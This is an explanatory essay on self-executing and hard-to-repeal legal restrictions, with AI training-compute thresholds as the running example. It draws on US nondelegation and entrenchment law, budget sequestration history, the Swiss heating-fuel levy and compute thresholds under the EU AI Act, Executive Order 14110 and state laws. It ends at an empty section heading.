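# Self-executing and hard-to-repeal restrictions on AI deployment and computing power

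## What makes a rule self-executing, and what makes it hard to repeal

A self-executing restriction on artificial intelligence is a rule that takes effect when a stated event occurs, without a further decision by a legislature or an official. A government could, for example, forbid the training of AI models above a certain size, or hold back their release, from the moment some measurement passes a fixed number. Some designs also include features that make the restriction harder to repeal than an ordinary rule of its kind, which lawyers call entrenchment. Congress has long written self-executing rules for tariffs and budgets. For AI, most of the stronger designs exist only as drafts. (Treaty lawyers use "self-executing" in another sense, for a treaty that domestic courts apply without further legislation.)

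A rule can be self-executing or hard to repeal without being both. A law may take effect automatically and be repealed by a simple majority a month later. A constitutional clause that is very hard to amend may still have no effect until an official acts on it.

### The parts of a rule

One possible rule is "no training run above X operations until Y". In a training run, a developer fits a model to data, and the operations are the arithmetic steps the computers perform during it.

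To enforce that sentence, a government has to settle four things. The first is the trigger, the event that brings the rule into effect, which here is a run that uses more than X operations. The second is who certifies that the trigger has occurred, which the sentence doesn't specify. The developer could report its own total, an inspector could audit it, or the company that rents out the chips could keep count. The third is the consequence, which is a prohibition here but could instead be a tax or a duty to report. The fourth is the way out of the prohibition, which here is Y.

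Y must be written as carefully as X. If Y is a date, the rule has a sunset clause, a provision that ends a law on a set day unless the legislature renews it. If Y is a condition, such as proof that some safety method works, the rule is a conditional halt and lasts until the condition is met. Nobody has to certify that 1 January 2030 has arrived, but a condition such as "until scientists agree that such systems are safe" requires somebody to decide which scientists count and what agreement means. If nobody has that job, the halt has no end.

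Engineers count X in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. The total for a whole run is the model's training compute, and a law that attaches a duty or prohibition to some amount of it sets a compute threshold. For the usual kind of language model there is a simple approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments that make up the training text. The 6 comes from the arithmetic. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again, so four more operations. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs

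6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

A chip that sustained 10^15 FLOP/s (operations per second) would need about 200 years for this training run, and 10,000 such chips would need about a week. If the threshold X is 10^25 operations, the run is lawful. If the developer raises the training text to 24 trillion tokens, the total rises to just over 10^25 and the run is forbidden. Anyone with the two inputs can calculate the total before the run starts, which is a large part of the appeal of training compute as a trigger.

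The estimate is still rough. It covers one training process on a fixed body of text, so a drafter has to decide whether later fine-tuning counts towards the same total. It also measures the computing power used to train a model, which is only a proxy for what the model can do.

### Laws that wait for an event

American law has long allowed Congress to pass statutes whose effect depends on later events. The leading case is *Field v. Clark* (1892), which concerned the Tariff Act of 1890. The Act let the President indefinitely suspend free trade in certain goods with countries that discriminated against American products. Opponents' argument that Congress had given away its power to make law failed in the Supreme Court by seven votes to two. According to Levy's *Field v. Clark 143 U.S. 649 (1892)*, the Court held that the President had received discretion but no legislative power, because Congress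 had set adequate standards to guide him.

The Court gave the test its lasting form in *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), another customs case. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that because Congress could let a rate-making body fix rates under a general rule, it could do the same for customs duties. In the passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *J.W. Hampton Jr. & Co. v. United States*, he required only that Congress give the person who fixes the rates an "intelligible principle" to follow.

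That standard has proved easy to meet. According to Coglianese (2019), the Court had disapproved only one statute on this ground, the National Industrial Recovery Act in 1935, and every other challenge had failed. Justia's *Delegation of Legislative Power* concludes that only the most sweeping delegations, with no standard at all, are at risk. On that record, a numerical compute threshold looks safe, and a restriction lasting "until the Secretary of Commerce finds that such systems can be controlled" would probably survive as well.

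The two versions would work very differently in practice, though. The President in *Field* had to judge whether another country was discriminating against American goods, and he could reach that judgement late or trade it away in a negotiation. A certifier who only has to check a number has much less discretion. Constituting America's *Field v. Clark (1892)* uses the comparison of a speed limit, where the legislature sets the figure and the police officer only finds that a driver has exceeded it. The officer can still choose not to enforce the limit. No rule is wholly automatic, so it is useful to ask of any design what happens when the certifier does nothing.

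The Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty* points to state trigger laws on abortion, Medicaid and rent control. Some trigger laws take effect automatically, while others require an official to act first. South Dakota's abortion ban took effect the day the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* in June 2022, whereas Mississippi's took effect ten days after the state's attorney general certified the ruling.

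A drafter can also reverse the default, so that the restriction stays in place if nobody acts. Congress did something like this with the Independent Payment Advisory Board, whose Medicare savings were to take effect unless Congress replaced them. Offline licensing would apply the same idea to equipment. A chip would run only while it held a valid signed permission, so it would stop if nobody signed a new one.

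### What it costs to undo a rule

How long a restriction lasts depends largely on where its authors put it. The table runs from easiest to hardest to undo, and the first five rows use American law.

| Means | Who can undo it | What that takes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The President | A signature |
| Agency rule | The agency, or Congress | A new rulemaking with public comment, open to challenge in court, or an act of Congress |
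| Statute | The legislature | For Congress, a majority in both houses and the President's signature, and usually 60 Senate votes to end debate |
| Voter initiative | The voters, and in some states the legislature | In California, another popular vote unless the initiative allows otherwise |
| Constitution | For the federal one, Congress and the states | The usual route is two thirds of both houses and three quarters of the states |
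| Treaty | The parties | Withdrawal on the treaty's terms, or renegotiation with the other parties |
| Installed hardware | Whoever makes or controls the equipment | Replacing or re-engineering the chips |

This order is approximate. Agency rules can be harder to repeal than their place in it suggests. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson 2026) describes what administrative lawyers call ossification, in which rulemaking has accumulated so much procedure that agencies cannot or will not update their rules and turn to informal guidance instead. A voter initiative, a measure that citizens put on the ballot by petition, is no harder to repeal than a statute in states where the legislature can repeal it by ordinary vote.

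Treaties are the hardest to classify. Inside the United States, a later statute can override a treaty, which is far easier than amending the Constitution. But as Posner and Vermeule (2002) note in *Legislative Entrenchment*, a majority in both houses cannot cancel the obligation to other countries. The consequences of leaving depend on how those countries respond. Limits built into hardware can lapse because chips wear out and owners replace them. A limit in this year's chips binds only as long as those chips matter, so somebody has to build it into the next generation too.

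Political obstacles outside the formal procedure also make repeal harder. *Superstatutory Entrenchment* (2011) examines the theory that certain statutes become entrenched through the social movements behind them and the agencies that carry them out. Levinson and Sachs, in *Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (2015), define entrenchment broadly, to include all the ways incumbents shield their favoured policies from normal democratic change, such as handing a decision to a court, an agency or an international body.

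### Binding the next legislature

In American law, a statute ordinarily cannot prevent its own repeal, because "one legislature may not bind the legislative authority of its successors", a principle that the Supreme Court traced to the English jurist William Blackstone in *United States v. Winstar* (1996). Courts usually apply this principle through the last-in-time rule, under which the later of two statutes prevails if no interpretation can reconcile them. Ohio once "permanently established" the town of Canfield as the seat of Mahoning County, and in *Newton v. Commissioners* (1879) the Supreme Court held that this did not bind later legislatures.

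If Congress enacted "no training run above X until Y", the next Congress could repeal it before Y occurred. A drafter might try to prevent this by adding that nobody may repeal the rule until Y. Julian Eule, a critic of entrenchment, called such a clause preconditional, meaning that it permits change only after a stated event. *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy* (Doran, 2018) sets out his categories, which also include an absolute bar on repeal, a bar for a fixed period, and a procedural hurdle such as a two-thirds vote. The word "until" can therefore mean only that the prohibition ends at Y, which is ordinary legislation, or also that nobody may repeal it before Y, which conflicts with the rule against binding successors.

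One common reason for that rule is that a statute stopping a later legislature from acting would work as a constitutional limit, and the Constitution can be amended only through the procedure in Article V. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport gave this reason in 1995, in a passage quoted in Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part II)* (2013).

Posner and Vermeule think the rule against legislatures binding their successors should be abolished. Their running example is a law that bans bicycles from a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A later majority could try to repeal the two-thirds clause first, by simple majority, and then the ban. To prevent this, the clause can also cover itself. They then imagine that the earlier legislature had instead replaced the park's smooth paths with gravel. This excludes cyclists just as thoroughly, because the later majority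 does not want to pay for new paving, yet nobody calls the gravel unconstitutional. They argue that if a legislature may bind its successors by changing the paths, it should also be allowed to bind them by changing the voting rule.

They add that Congress may write sunset clauses, which force a later legislature to act to keep a law, whereas entrenchment makes a law harder for a later legislature to repeal. They answer the Article V objection by arguing that an entrenching statute is not an amendment, since it can neither enlarge the powers of government nor remove constitutional rights, and a real amendment can overturn it.

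John Roberts and Erwin Chemerinsky replied in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation* (2003). By Doran's account, they argued that the clause letting each house of Congress determine its own rules gives every Congress the same full authority over how it enacts laws. Paul Kahn, another critic, appealed to popular sovereignty. Doran finds both arguments circular because each assumes the point in dispute, that the later majority's authority should prevail over the earlier one's. He is just as critical of Posner and Vermeule's reading of the Constitution.

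His own objection is practical, and I-beams of theory aside, it is the one that matters most to a drafter.

Each house of Congress is the final judge of its own procedure, so a later Congress that ignored an entrenching clause would make its new law valid by treating it as valid. Doran therefore distinguishes hard entrenchment, which strictly binds a later majority, from soft entrenchment, which only puts obstacles in its way. He doubts that hard entrenchment exists in federal law. Posner and Vermeule take no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched statute.

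Anyone drafting an AI law can use soft entrenchment. The National Emergencies Act, for instance, provides that a later law supersedes it only if that law refers to the Act and declares that it does so. A simple majority can still repeal the Act, but must do so explicitly.

A legislature could evade even a validly entrenched rule. Posner and Vermeule use the example of a ban on bicycles in a park, where the legislature could redefine "bicycle", order the police to concentrate on litter, or close the park and reopen it as a "recreational area". A legislature that disliked a compute limit could likewise redefine "training run" or cut the inspectors' budget. Posner and Vermeule regard evasion as a problem that courts face with every kind of law. That is a fair defence of entrenchment in theory, but it does little to reassure someone relying on the limit.

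### Whether AI is a good case for it

The argument for binding later decision-makers on AI starts with competition. Skladany reports in *Adaptive AI Laws* that many AI engineers admit to neglecting safeguards for fear of falling behind less careful rivals. A government that can lift a limit at any time faces a similar temptation whenever another country pulls ahead, and companies that expect it to lift the limit have less reason to comply. Posner and Vermeule's best examples are similar. Lenders may charge a government less interest if its successor cannot repudiate the debt without a supermajority. Members of Congress may all do better by committing themselves beforehand to closing military bases if they agree that the bases must close but each expect to yield to local voters.

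Industry influence is a reason to commit early. Skladany warns that delay can produce "a new cadre of billionaires ready to capture future regulatory processes". If he is right, a legislature is freer to act against the industry's wishes now than it will be in ten years. Some harm also can't be reversed by a later vote. For example, no parliament can recall a dangerous model once a developer has published it for anyone to copy. A legislature that leaves AI alone therefore also limits its successors' choices.

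All of this supports acting early, but it supports entrenchment only if today's majority is likely to judge better than tomorrow's, which the critics deny. Eule objected that entrenchment "prevents those with the greatest knowledge of societal needs from acting". Roberts and Chemerinsky feared that it would magnify the effects of temporary radical majorities and make government less responsive to a changing consensus.

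Not knowing the future is an especially serious problem when regulating AI. Dickinson argues that regulators of fast-moving technology end up "codifying answers before the questions have even stabilized". If developers learn to get the same abilities from a tenth of the training compute, a compute threshold of X that only a supermajority can change would miss the models it was meant to stop. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* similarly criticizes the European Union's rules as the product of a linear, industrial mindset, and recommends modular rules with several triggers.

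Dickinson also sees industry influence as a reason not to entrench early AI laws. He argues that large companies help to write early rules and small ones struggle to comply with them. His example is Mississippi's age-verification law for social media, after which the small network Bluesky withdrew from the state. Entrenching an early AI law could lock in the version that incumbents helped to write. He would instead rely on general law, such as suits for damages, and let judges adapt it case by case. Such suits work best when somebody survives to sue and money can make up for the loss, so his approach does not address the worry about irreversible harm.

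Doran thinks neither flexibility nor commitment is better in general. Commitment suits government debt, while flexibility suits fields sensitive to changing conditions, such as national security. AI shares features with both. A legislature could combine them by making the prohibition hard to repeal and letting an agency adjust X under a stated principle, as *Hampton* allows. But an agency under pressure could raise X until the prohibition covered nothing.

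### Skladany's adaptive laws

Skladany, a law professor at Penn State, wants legislatures to pass AI laws now that change automatically as AI develops. He proposes three devices. A trigger switches a rule on at a set point. For example, once models reached a chosen benchmark, developers could no longer train them on material about human behavioural weaknesses, such as herd behaviour. A sliding scale tightens or loosens a rule gradually, and could let AI companies use more energy as the economy moves towards renewable sources. A decision tree sets out in advance which laws would apply under different conditions. It might add unemployment benefits or a universal wage if job losses mounted, or improve sick leave if the number of jobs grew.

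As part of the scheme, Skladany also asks legislators to consider future bans on particular uses or on whole models. His example is AI systems joined to robots that synthesise new biological agents without human hands. He compares his triggers with AI companies' "if-then" promises to add a safeguard once a model has a given capability. He considers these promises insufficient because they do not cover every company, carry no penalties and let private firms decide what is enough.

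He does not want to entrench any of his proposed laws. Legislators "could always change the adaptive regulations", he writes, and he presents this as a selling point for politicians who hesitate to regulate something they do not understand. It also means his laws do not break the rule that one legislature cannot bind the next. But it leaves them with no protection against the competitive pressure and industry capture that he gives as reasons for passing them.

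Certification is the harder gap. Employment figures are published, but a law that responds to job losses *from AI* needs someone to determine what caused them. Skladany's proposal to restrict children's access to AI if it turns out to harm their education has the same problem. He leaves the choice of benchmarks to politicians and their expert advisers, and until they choose, his triggers depend more on judgement than on measurement.

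## Automatic budget rules in the United States and Switzerland

Budget rules mostly avoid the certification problem in Skladany's proposals because governments already track their spending and revenue. The United States has tied automatic spending cuts to such figures since 1985, and Switzerland has had a similar automatic rule for a tax on heating fuels since 2008. Both countries have used these rules long enough to show how legislatures act when the automatic measures are due.

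### The Medicare board

The Affordable Care Act of 2010 created the Independent Payment Advisory Board to slow the growth of spending on Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. Its fifteen members, nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate, were to propose savings in years when spending was on course to grow too fast. Each year from 2013, the Chief Actuary of the agency that runs Medicare certified whether this was the case by comparing projected growth in spending per person, averaged over five years, with a target rate. The target was the average of general and medical inflation through 2017, and growth in GDP per person plus one percentage point from 2018.

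If growth exceeded the target, the actuary also set the amount that the board had to save. The formula stands in the United States Code's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011):

required savings = projected Medicare spending × the smaller of excess growth and a cap

The cap on required savings rose from 0.5 per cent of Medicare spending for 2015 to 1.5 per cent from 2018. Under the 1.5 per cent cap, if Medicare spent $700 billion, growth of 0.8 percentage points above the target would have required savings of $5.6 billion, and growth of 2 points above it would have required $10.5 billion, the maximum.

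The board had until 15 January to send Congress a proposal. It could not ration care, raise premiums or reduce benefits, so most of the savings had to come from payments to doctors, insurers and other suppliers. If the board sent nothing, the Secretary of Health and Human Services had to write the proposal. Either way, the Secretary had to carry out the proposal on 15 August unless Congress first passed a law superseding it.

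Congress could substitute its own cuts, but neither house was supposed to consider a bill that saved less or changed these procedures. The Senate could waive that restriction only with the votes of three fifths of its members. The statute allowed Congress to end the process altogether only through a joint resolution whose wording it fixed. A member had to introduce the resolution by 1 February 2017, three fifths of the members had to vote for it, and it had to become law by 15 August 2017.

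The text was even stricter for proposals from 2020 onwards. It listed two conditions for blocking them, a superseding law and the 2017 resolution, joined by "and". Read literally, this meant that Congress could no longer replace the board's cuts once the window had closed. *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (Hahn, Davis and Liu, 2017) treats the two conditions as alternatives.

The House rejected these limits. It adopted a rule on the opening day of each new Congress in 2013, 2015 and 2017 that switched off the procedures. The statute stated that either house could do so at any time, which is Doran's practical objection to entrenchment.

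The trigger was never met either. In 2015 and 2016, official projections showed the board starting work in 2017. Medicare spending then grew more slowly than expected. The five annual growth figures behind the 2017 determination average about 2.2 per cent, against a target of about 2.9 per cent, and the projected start moved to 2021. Cuts would have followed in 2023, on the three-year cycle described in KFF's *FAQs*. Nobody had been nominated to the board, as it had no work to do.

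Members of Congress introduced three resolutions in time for the 2017 window. In July, Grealy (2017) told a House committee in *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program* that hundreds of organisations wanted the board abolished and that a majority of the House had cosponsored a repeal bill. The window closed despite this support, and the Senate resolution listed in LegiScan's *US SJR17* (2017) died in committee.

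Six months later Congress repealed the board by ordinary statute, although the drafters had tried to allow repeal only through a special resolution in 2017. The repeal was in section 52001 of the Bipartisan Budget Act, which President Trump signed on 9 February 2018. The Act passed the Senate by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The House vote fell short of the three fifths that the special resolution would have needed.

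Although the board had cut nothing, the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of bills, expected its repeal to increase Medicare spending by $17.5 billion between 2022 and 2027. Hahn and colleagues report that the expected saving was initially only about $60 a year for each person on Medicare. Physicians, however, expected to bear a disproportionate share of the cuts, because hospitals and some other providers were exempt until 2020. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Final Government Funding Bill Includes Several ASA Priorities* (2018) counts the repeal as a victory over "15 non-elected and unaccountable appointees".

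No court ever decided whether the board was constitutional. A physician sued in *Coons v. Lew*, arguing that Congress had given the board no intelligible principle to follow. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the harm he feared depended on events that might not happen, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in 2015. For the same reason, a court could dismiss a challenge to a compute threshold that no developer had yet reached.

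### Gramm-Rudman-Hollings and the certifier

Sequestration, the oldest of the American rules, automatically cancels spending that Congress has already approved. It cuts every programme that the law does not exempt by the same percentage. Congress first used it in the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act of 12 December 1985, known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its sponsors. The Act set a maximum deficit for each year from 1986, falling to zero in 1991. If the projected deficit exceeded the maximum by more than a set margin, the President had to order cuts.

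Phil Gramm, one of the sponsors, later said he had never wanted the cuts to happen. In testimony quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration as a Budget Enforcement Process* (2025), he said the aim was "to have the threat of the sequester force compromise and action".

Congress made the Comptroller General, who heads its audit office, responsible for reviewing the budget estimates and specifying the cuts, which the President then had to order. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices found this arrangement unconstitutional. The Los Angeles Times' *Key Deficit-Law Provision Voided* reports that the majority objected because only Congress could remove the Comptroller General, and Congress may not keep that power over an officer who carries out the law. The majority rejected the government's argument that he was only doing arithmetic, because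 projecting revenue and spending called for independent judgement.

After *Bowsher*, Congress can make a federal restriction automatic but cannot assign the certification that triggers it to an official whom only Congress can dismiss. Even if drafters distrusted the executive, they could not have a congressional office measure training compute and order a halt, although Congress could still ask such an office for advice.

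A law signed in September 1987 moved the task to the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), who works for the President. It also relaxed the deficit targets, because the cuts needed to meet them had grown too large for Congress to accept.

The President ordered cuts under the deficit targets three times, as set out in the Congressional Research Service's *Budget Sequesters*:

| Budget year | Cuts ordered | What happened next |
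|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | They stood |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | A budget agreement rescinded them |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | A later law reduced them to $4.55 billion |

In those three years the deficit still exceeded its target by about $60 billion on average, partly because the trigger used a forecast. The actual 1990 deficit was $220.4 billion. According to GAO's *Budget Issues*, an accurate forecast would have required cuts of $120.4 billion, more than seven times what the President ordered. Even with a lawful certifier, a rule can respond far too weakly if its trigger depends on a forecast. A compute threshold has less of this problem because developers can calculate in advance whether they will cross it.

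In 1990 Congress replaced the deficit targets with two limits on its own decisions. It capped the spending it approves each year and required new tax cuts and benefit increases to be offset by new revenue or spending cuts. These rules protected savings that Congress had just agreed to, whereas the deficit targets were meant to force an agreement that did not exist. The new rules held reasonably well for most of the decade.

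Once the budget moved into surplus, the limits began to prevent things that both parties wanted. According to Keith's *Techniques for Preventing a Budget Sequester* (2002), Congress raised the caps for 2001 and 2002. It also avoided cuts of $10.5 billion in 2001 and $130.3 billion in 2002 by removing costs from the official tally. In December 2002, it set every remaining balance to zero.

### The Budget Control Act of 2011

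Congress used the threat of automatic cuts again in August 2011. Under the Budget Control Act, a joint committee had to find at least $1.2 trillion in deficit reduction over ten years. If its bill did not become law by 15 January 2012, automatic cuts would begin in 2013, half of them to defence and half to other programmes. The drafters expected each party to find one half intolerable. The committee failed, and the trigger took effect with no further vote.

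The Act set out how to calculate the cuts. The government subtracted 18 per cent from the $1.2 trillion for interest it would no longer have to pay, then divided the remaining $984 billion by nine years, which gave about $109 billion a year. Before the first cuts took effect, Congress postponed them to 1 March 2013 and cancelled two months' worth, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011*. The remaining cuts for that year, about $85 billion, went ahead.

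The automatic procedure set yearly caps on spending, but laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 raised them for every year from 2014 to 2021. The 2018 law, which also repealed the Medicare board, raised the 2018 caps by $80 billion for defence and $63 billion for everything else.

Another part of the same Act, which cuts mandatory spending (programmes such as Medicare that continue without a yearly vote), has lasted. The government has carried out these cuts in full every year since 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Annual Sequester of Mandatory Spending*, and Congress has repeatedly extended them, most recently to 2032. Social Security, for pensioners, and Medicaid, for people on low incomes, are exempt, and Medicare payments are cut by at most 2 per cent.

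The two parts had the same trigger and the same certifier, but differed in what happened if Congress did nothing. Congress has to pass spending bills every year, and each round of negotiation was a chance to raise the caps. The cuts to mandatory spending continued unless Congress acted to stop them. Extending those cuts also counts as a saving that can offset the cost of something else, and in 2013 Congress used it to help pay for higher caps.

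### Pay-as-you-go without the cuts

The Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act of 2010 revived the requirement that Congress offset the cost of new tax cuts and benefit increases. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) keeps two running tallies, called scorecards, of what new laws add to the deficit, one averaging the cost over five years and the other over ten. If a year's laws add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, OMB enters $2 billion a year on the first scorecard and $4 billion a year on the second. If either scorecard shows a net cost when the congressional session ends, the President has 14 days to order cuts, and the larger figure sets their size.

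No President has ever ordered spending cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act. Congress can keep a cost off the law's scorecards by labeling it an emergency or by writing into a bill that the bill's costs do not count. It can also wait until a balance has built up and set it to zero. The Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026) lists 82 measures passed between 2010 and 2025 that kept costs off the scorecards and five that cleared the balances. Together these laws removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

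Congress cleared its largest scorecard balances in late 2025. That year's laws had put $529 billion a year on the five-year scorecard, and cuts of that size were due within weeks. Congress cleared the balances through a government funding bill, with a provision that they "shall be zero".

Large tax and spending bills often go through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass them by simple majority. As House Budget Committee Democrats point out, a reconciliation bill cannot exempt itself from pay-as-you-go, so the exemption needs separate legislation, which usually takes 60 votes. The opposition could therefore have blocked the waiver and let the cuts fall on the majority's programmes, but it has never done so. In 2017 Democrats opposed the Republican tax law, yet a bipartisan funding bill still exempted the law from the scorecards.

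The penalty had also become too large to be credible. Social Security and Medicaid are exempt, and Medicare can lose no more than 4 per cent, so the cuts have to come from the small remainder. In 2022 the scorecard showed a balance of $742 billion. The American Action Forum's *Congress Broke PAYGO* argues that OMB could not have complied with the law, because far less than that was left to cut. Neither party had a reason to let the cuts take effect, since they would have abolished whole programmes.

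### The Swiss levy on heating fuels

Switzerland charges a levy on the carbon dioxide from heating oil, natural gas and coal, but not from petrol or diesel. Parliament set a maximum rate in the CO2 Act, and the Federal Council, the seven-member national government, published a schedule in advance that tied each increase to an emissions target. If emissions from heating fuels exceeded the target in a given year, the rate went up about two years later.

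| From | Levy per tonne of CO2 |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 12 francs |
| 2010 | 36 francs |
| 2014 | 60 francs |
| 2016 | 84 francs |
| 2018 | 96 francs |
| 2022 | 120 francs |

The schedule provided for an increase to 24 francs in 2009, but the levy stayed at 12 because emissions in 2007 met their target. The last increase took effect because emissions in 2020 were 31 per cent below their 1990 level, and the target was at least 33 per cent.

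In June 2021, 51.6 per cent of voters rejected a new CO2 Act that would have raised the levy's maximum to 210 francs. The existing Act and its schedule stayed in force, so six months later the levy rose to 120 francs, or about 32 centimes on a litre of heating oil, without a new vote.

The use of the revenue explains this better than formal protection does. The Act allowed but did not require the Federal Council to raise the rate, so ministers could have amended their own schedule at any time. About two thirds of the revenue goes back to residents and businesses. Each resident receives the same amount as a deduction from their health insurance bill, so a household that uses little heating fuel can get back more than it pays. Most of the rest pays for insulating buildings and replacing boilers. Companies with heavy energy use, which would otherwise have had the most reason to fight the levy,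 can avoid it if they commit to cutting emissions.

The steps were also small and known years ahead, and the trigger depended on past emissions reported by the Federal Office for the Environment rather than on a forecast. Still, the levy never exceeded parliament's maximum of 120 francs, which parliament kept when it next revised the Act. The Swiss record therefore shows that a modest automatic increase can last, but not whether a severe one would.

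### Which features predicted survival

Formal barriers to repeal protected these rules less than a drafter might hope. The Medicare board had the strongest protection of the six, but it was repealed before it had any members. The Swiss schedule and the cuts to mandatory spending had almost no protection, and both have outlasted the board. Six rules from two countries are too few to settle how well such barriers work, and the rules differ in many other ways.

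The certifier mattered mainly at the start. *Bowsher* stopped the first version of sequestration, and a poor forecast weakened the cuts of 1990. After that, officials generally reported what the law required. In 2025 OMB recorded the $529 billion as required, and Congress changed the number. An honest certifier keeps a rule from being quietly neglected but cannot stop a legislature that is willing to override it openly.

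The best guide to whether these rules survived is who bore the cost. Physicians were organised and expected to lose a good deal from the Medicare board, while its benefits were spread over everybody else. The pay-as-you-go rule would have cut so many programmes at once that neither party would defend the cuts. Swiss households got much of their money back, and the firms with the most to lose had another way to comply.

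A legislature can waive a rule more easily when it can attach the waiver to a law it has to pass anyway, and this matters more than the number of votes required. Congress put most of its waivers into bills that funded the government, so a member who objected would have had to risk a shutdown. The Swiss levy and the mandatory cuts needed no yearly bill, so their opponents had to mount a separate effort to change them.

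A limit on training compute would be harder to keep in place because its costs would fall heavily on a few rich companies, much as the Medicare cuts would have fallen on physicians, while the people it protected would hardly notice the benefit. A tax on computing that returned its revenue to residents would be closer to the Swiss levy. But the levy lasted partly because it was mild, and a rule meant to stop a training run would have to make the run too expensive for the developer.

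## Training-compute thresholds in the EU, the US states and a revoked executive order

A 2023 presidential order, the European Union's AI Act and laws in California, New York and Illinois have all attached legal duties to training compute above a fixed number of operations. None of them caps training compute. A developer that crosses the threshold has to report, publish or test something, and can then go on training and selling the model. (A bill in Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would instead use a threshold of 10^25 FLOP as part of a halt.) The five thresholds work so similarly that most of the difference in how they have fared comes from the type of legal instrument that contains them.

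| Rule | Threshold (operations) | Status in October 2026 | What it takes to change the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Revoked in January 2025 | While in force, a decision by the Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force | A Commission act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | In force | A new statute |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new statute |
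| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | Signed in July 2026 | A new statute |

### The revoked order

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) on 30 October 2023. It gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", which are broadly trained models that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping non-experts to make biological weapons. Companies had to report their training plans, who held the finished model, how they protected it from theft, and how it performed in tests that tried to provoke dangerous behaviour.

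The Secretary was to define which models the order covered and to update the definition regularly. Until then, the order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These thresholds would have stayed in place if the Secretary had never written a definition.

A second trigger required anyone who acquired or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. A cluster qualified if its machines were in one data centre, were linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP/s. At that maximum, a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. At 40 per cent of the maximum, which is closer to what training runs achieve, it would need about a month.

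In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, proposed a permanent version in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The rule would have required companies to report every quarter on their plans for the next six months. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected to compute thresholds on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

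The rule was still a proposal when President Trump took office. On his first day, 20 January 2025, he revoked the order, which was less than fifteen months old. It was the 59th of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He did not have to show that the threshold was badly chosen, or even mention it. An agency rule would have offered some more protection, though not necessarily much. The Commerce Department abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, an export control that also used 10^26, four months after issuing it.

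Trump's own order of June 2026 instead relies on classified benchmarking to decide which models it covers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A benchmark measures ability directly, but nobody outside the government can check a classified test. The next president can revoke this order just as easily.

### From threshold to enforcement in the EU

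The AI Act applies extra duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which broadly means the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model belongs in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, so compute serves as evidence of capability, which is the legal trigger.

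Article 52 of the EU AI Act (*Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*, ai-act-law.eu) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute threshold or of learning that it will meet it. The second case matters more in practice because developers plan a large run and reserve the chips well before it begins, so, as Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* sets out, they can know in advance that they will cross the threshold.

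When it notifies the Commission, the provider can dispute the classification by presenting substantiated arguments that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these arguments must concern the model's capabilities. A provider therefore can't avoid the classification by showing that the threshold is a poor proxy in general. The duties apply even while the Commission considers the case.

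The Commission can designate a model even if its provider doesn't report it. It can also designate a model below the 10^25 threshold whose capabilities or impact match those of models above it. None of the state laws has an equivalent.

Providers in the higher class must test their models, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes these duties. The duties have applied since August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

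The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these providers a year later, on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk and fine those who do not comply. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. This last power is the closest the Act comes to stopping a model, but no threshold triggers it. Officials have to decide that a restriction is necessary, and the provider can challenge their decision in court.

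The compute threshold makes classification nearly automatic but leaves all later decisions to judgement. Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the Act builds the uncertainty about these models into the law instead of resolving it, with "systemic risk" as a flexible category. That criticism fits the later decisions, such as whether the Commission should accept a rebuttal or order a recall, better than the initial test of whether a model used more than 10^25 FLOP, which has a factual answer.

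### Repeal, and delay by amendment

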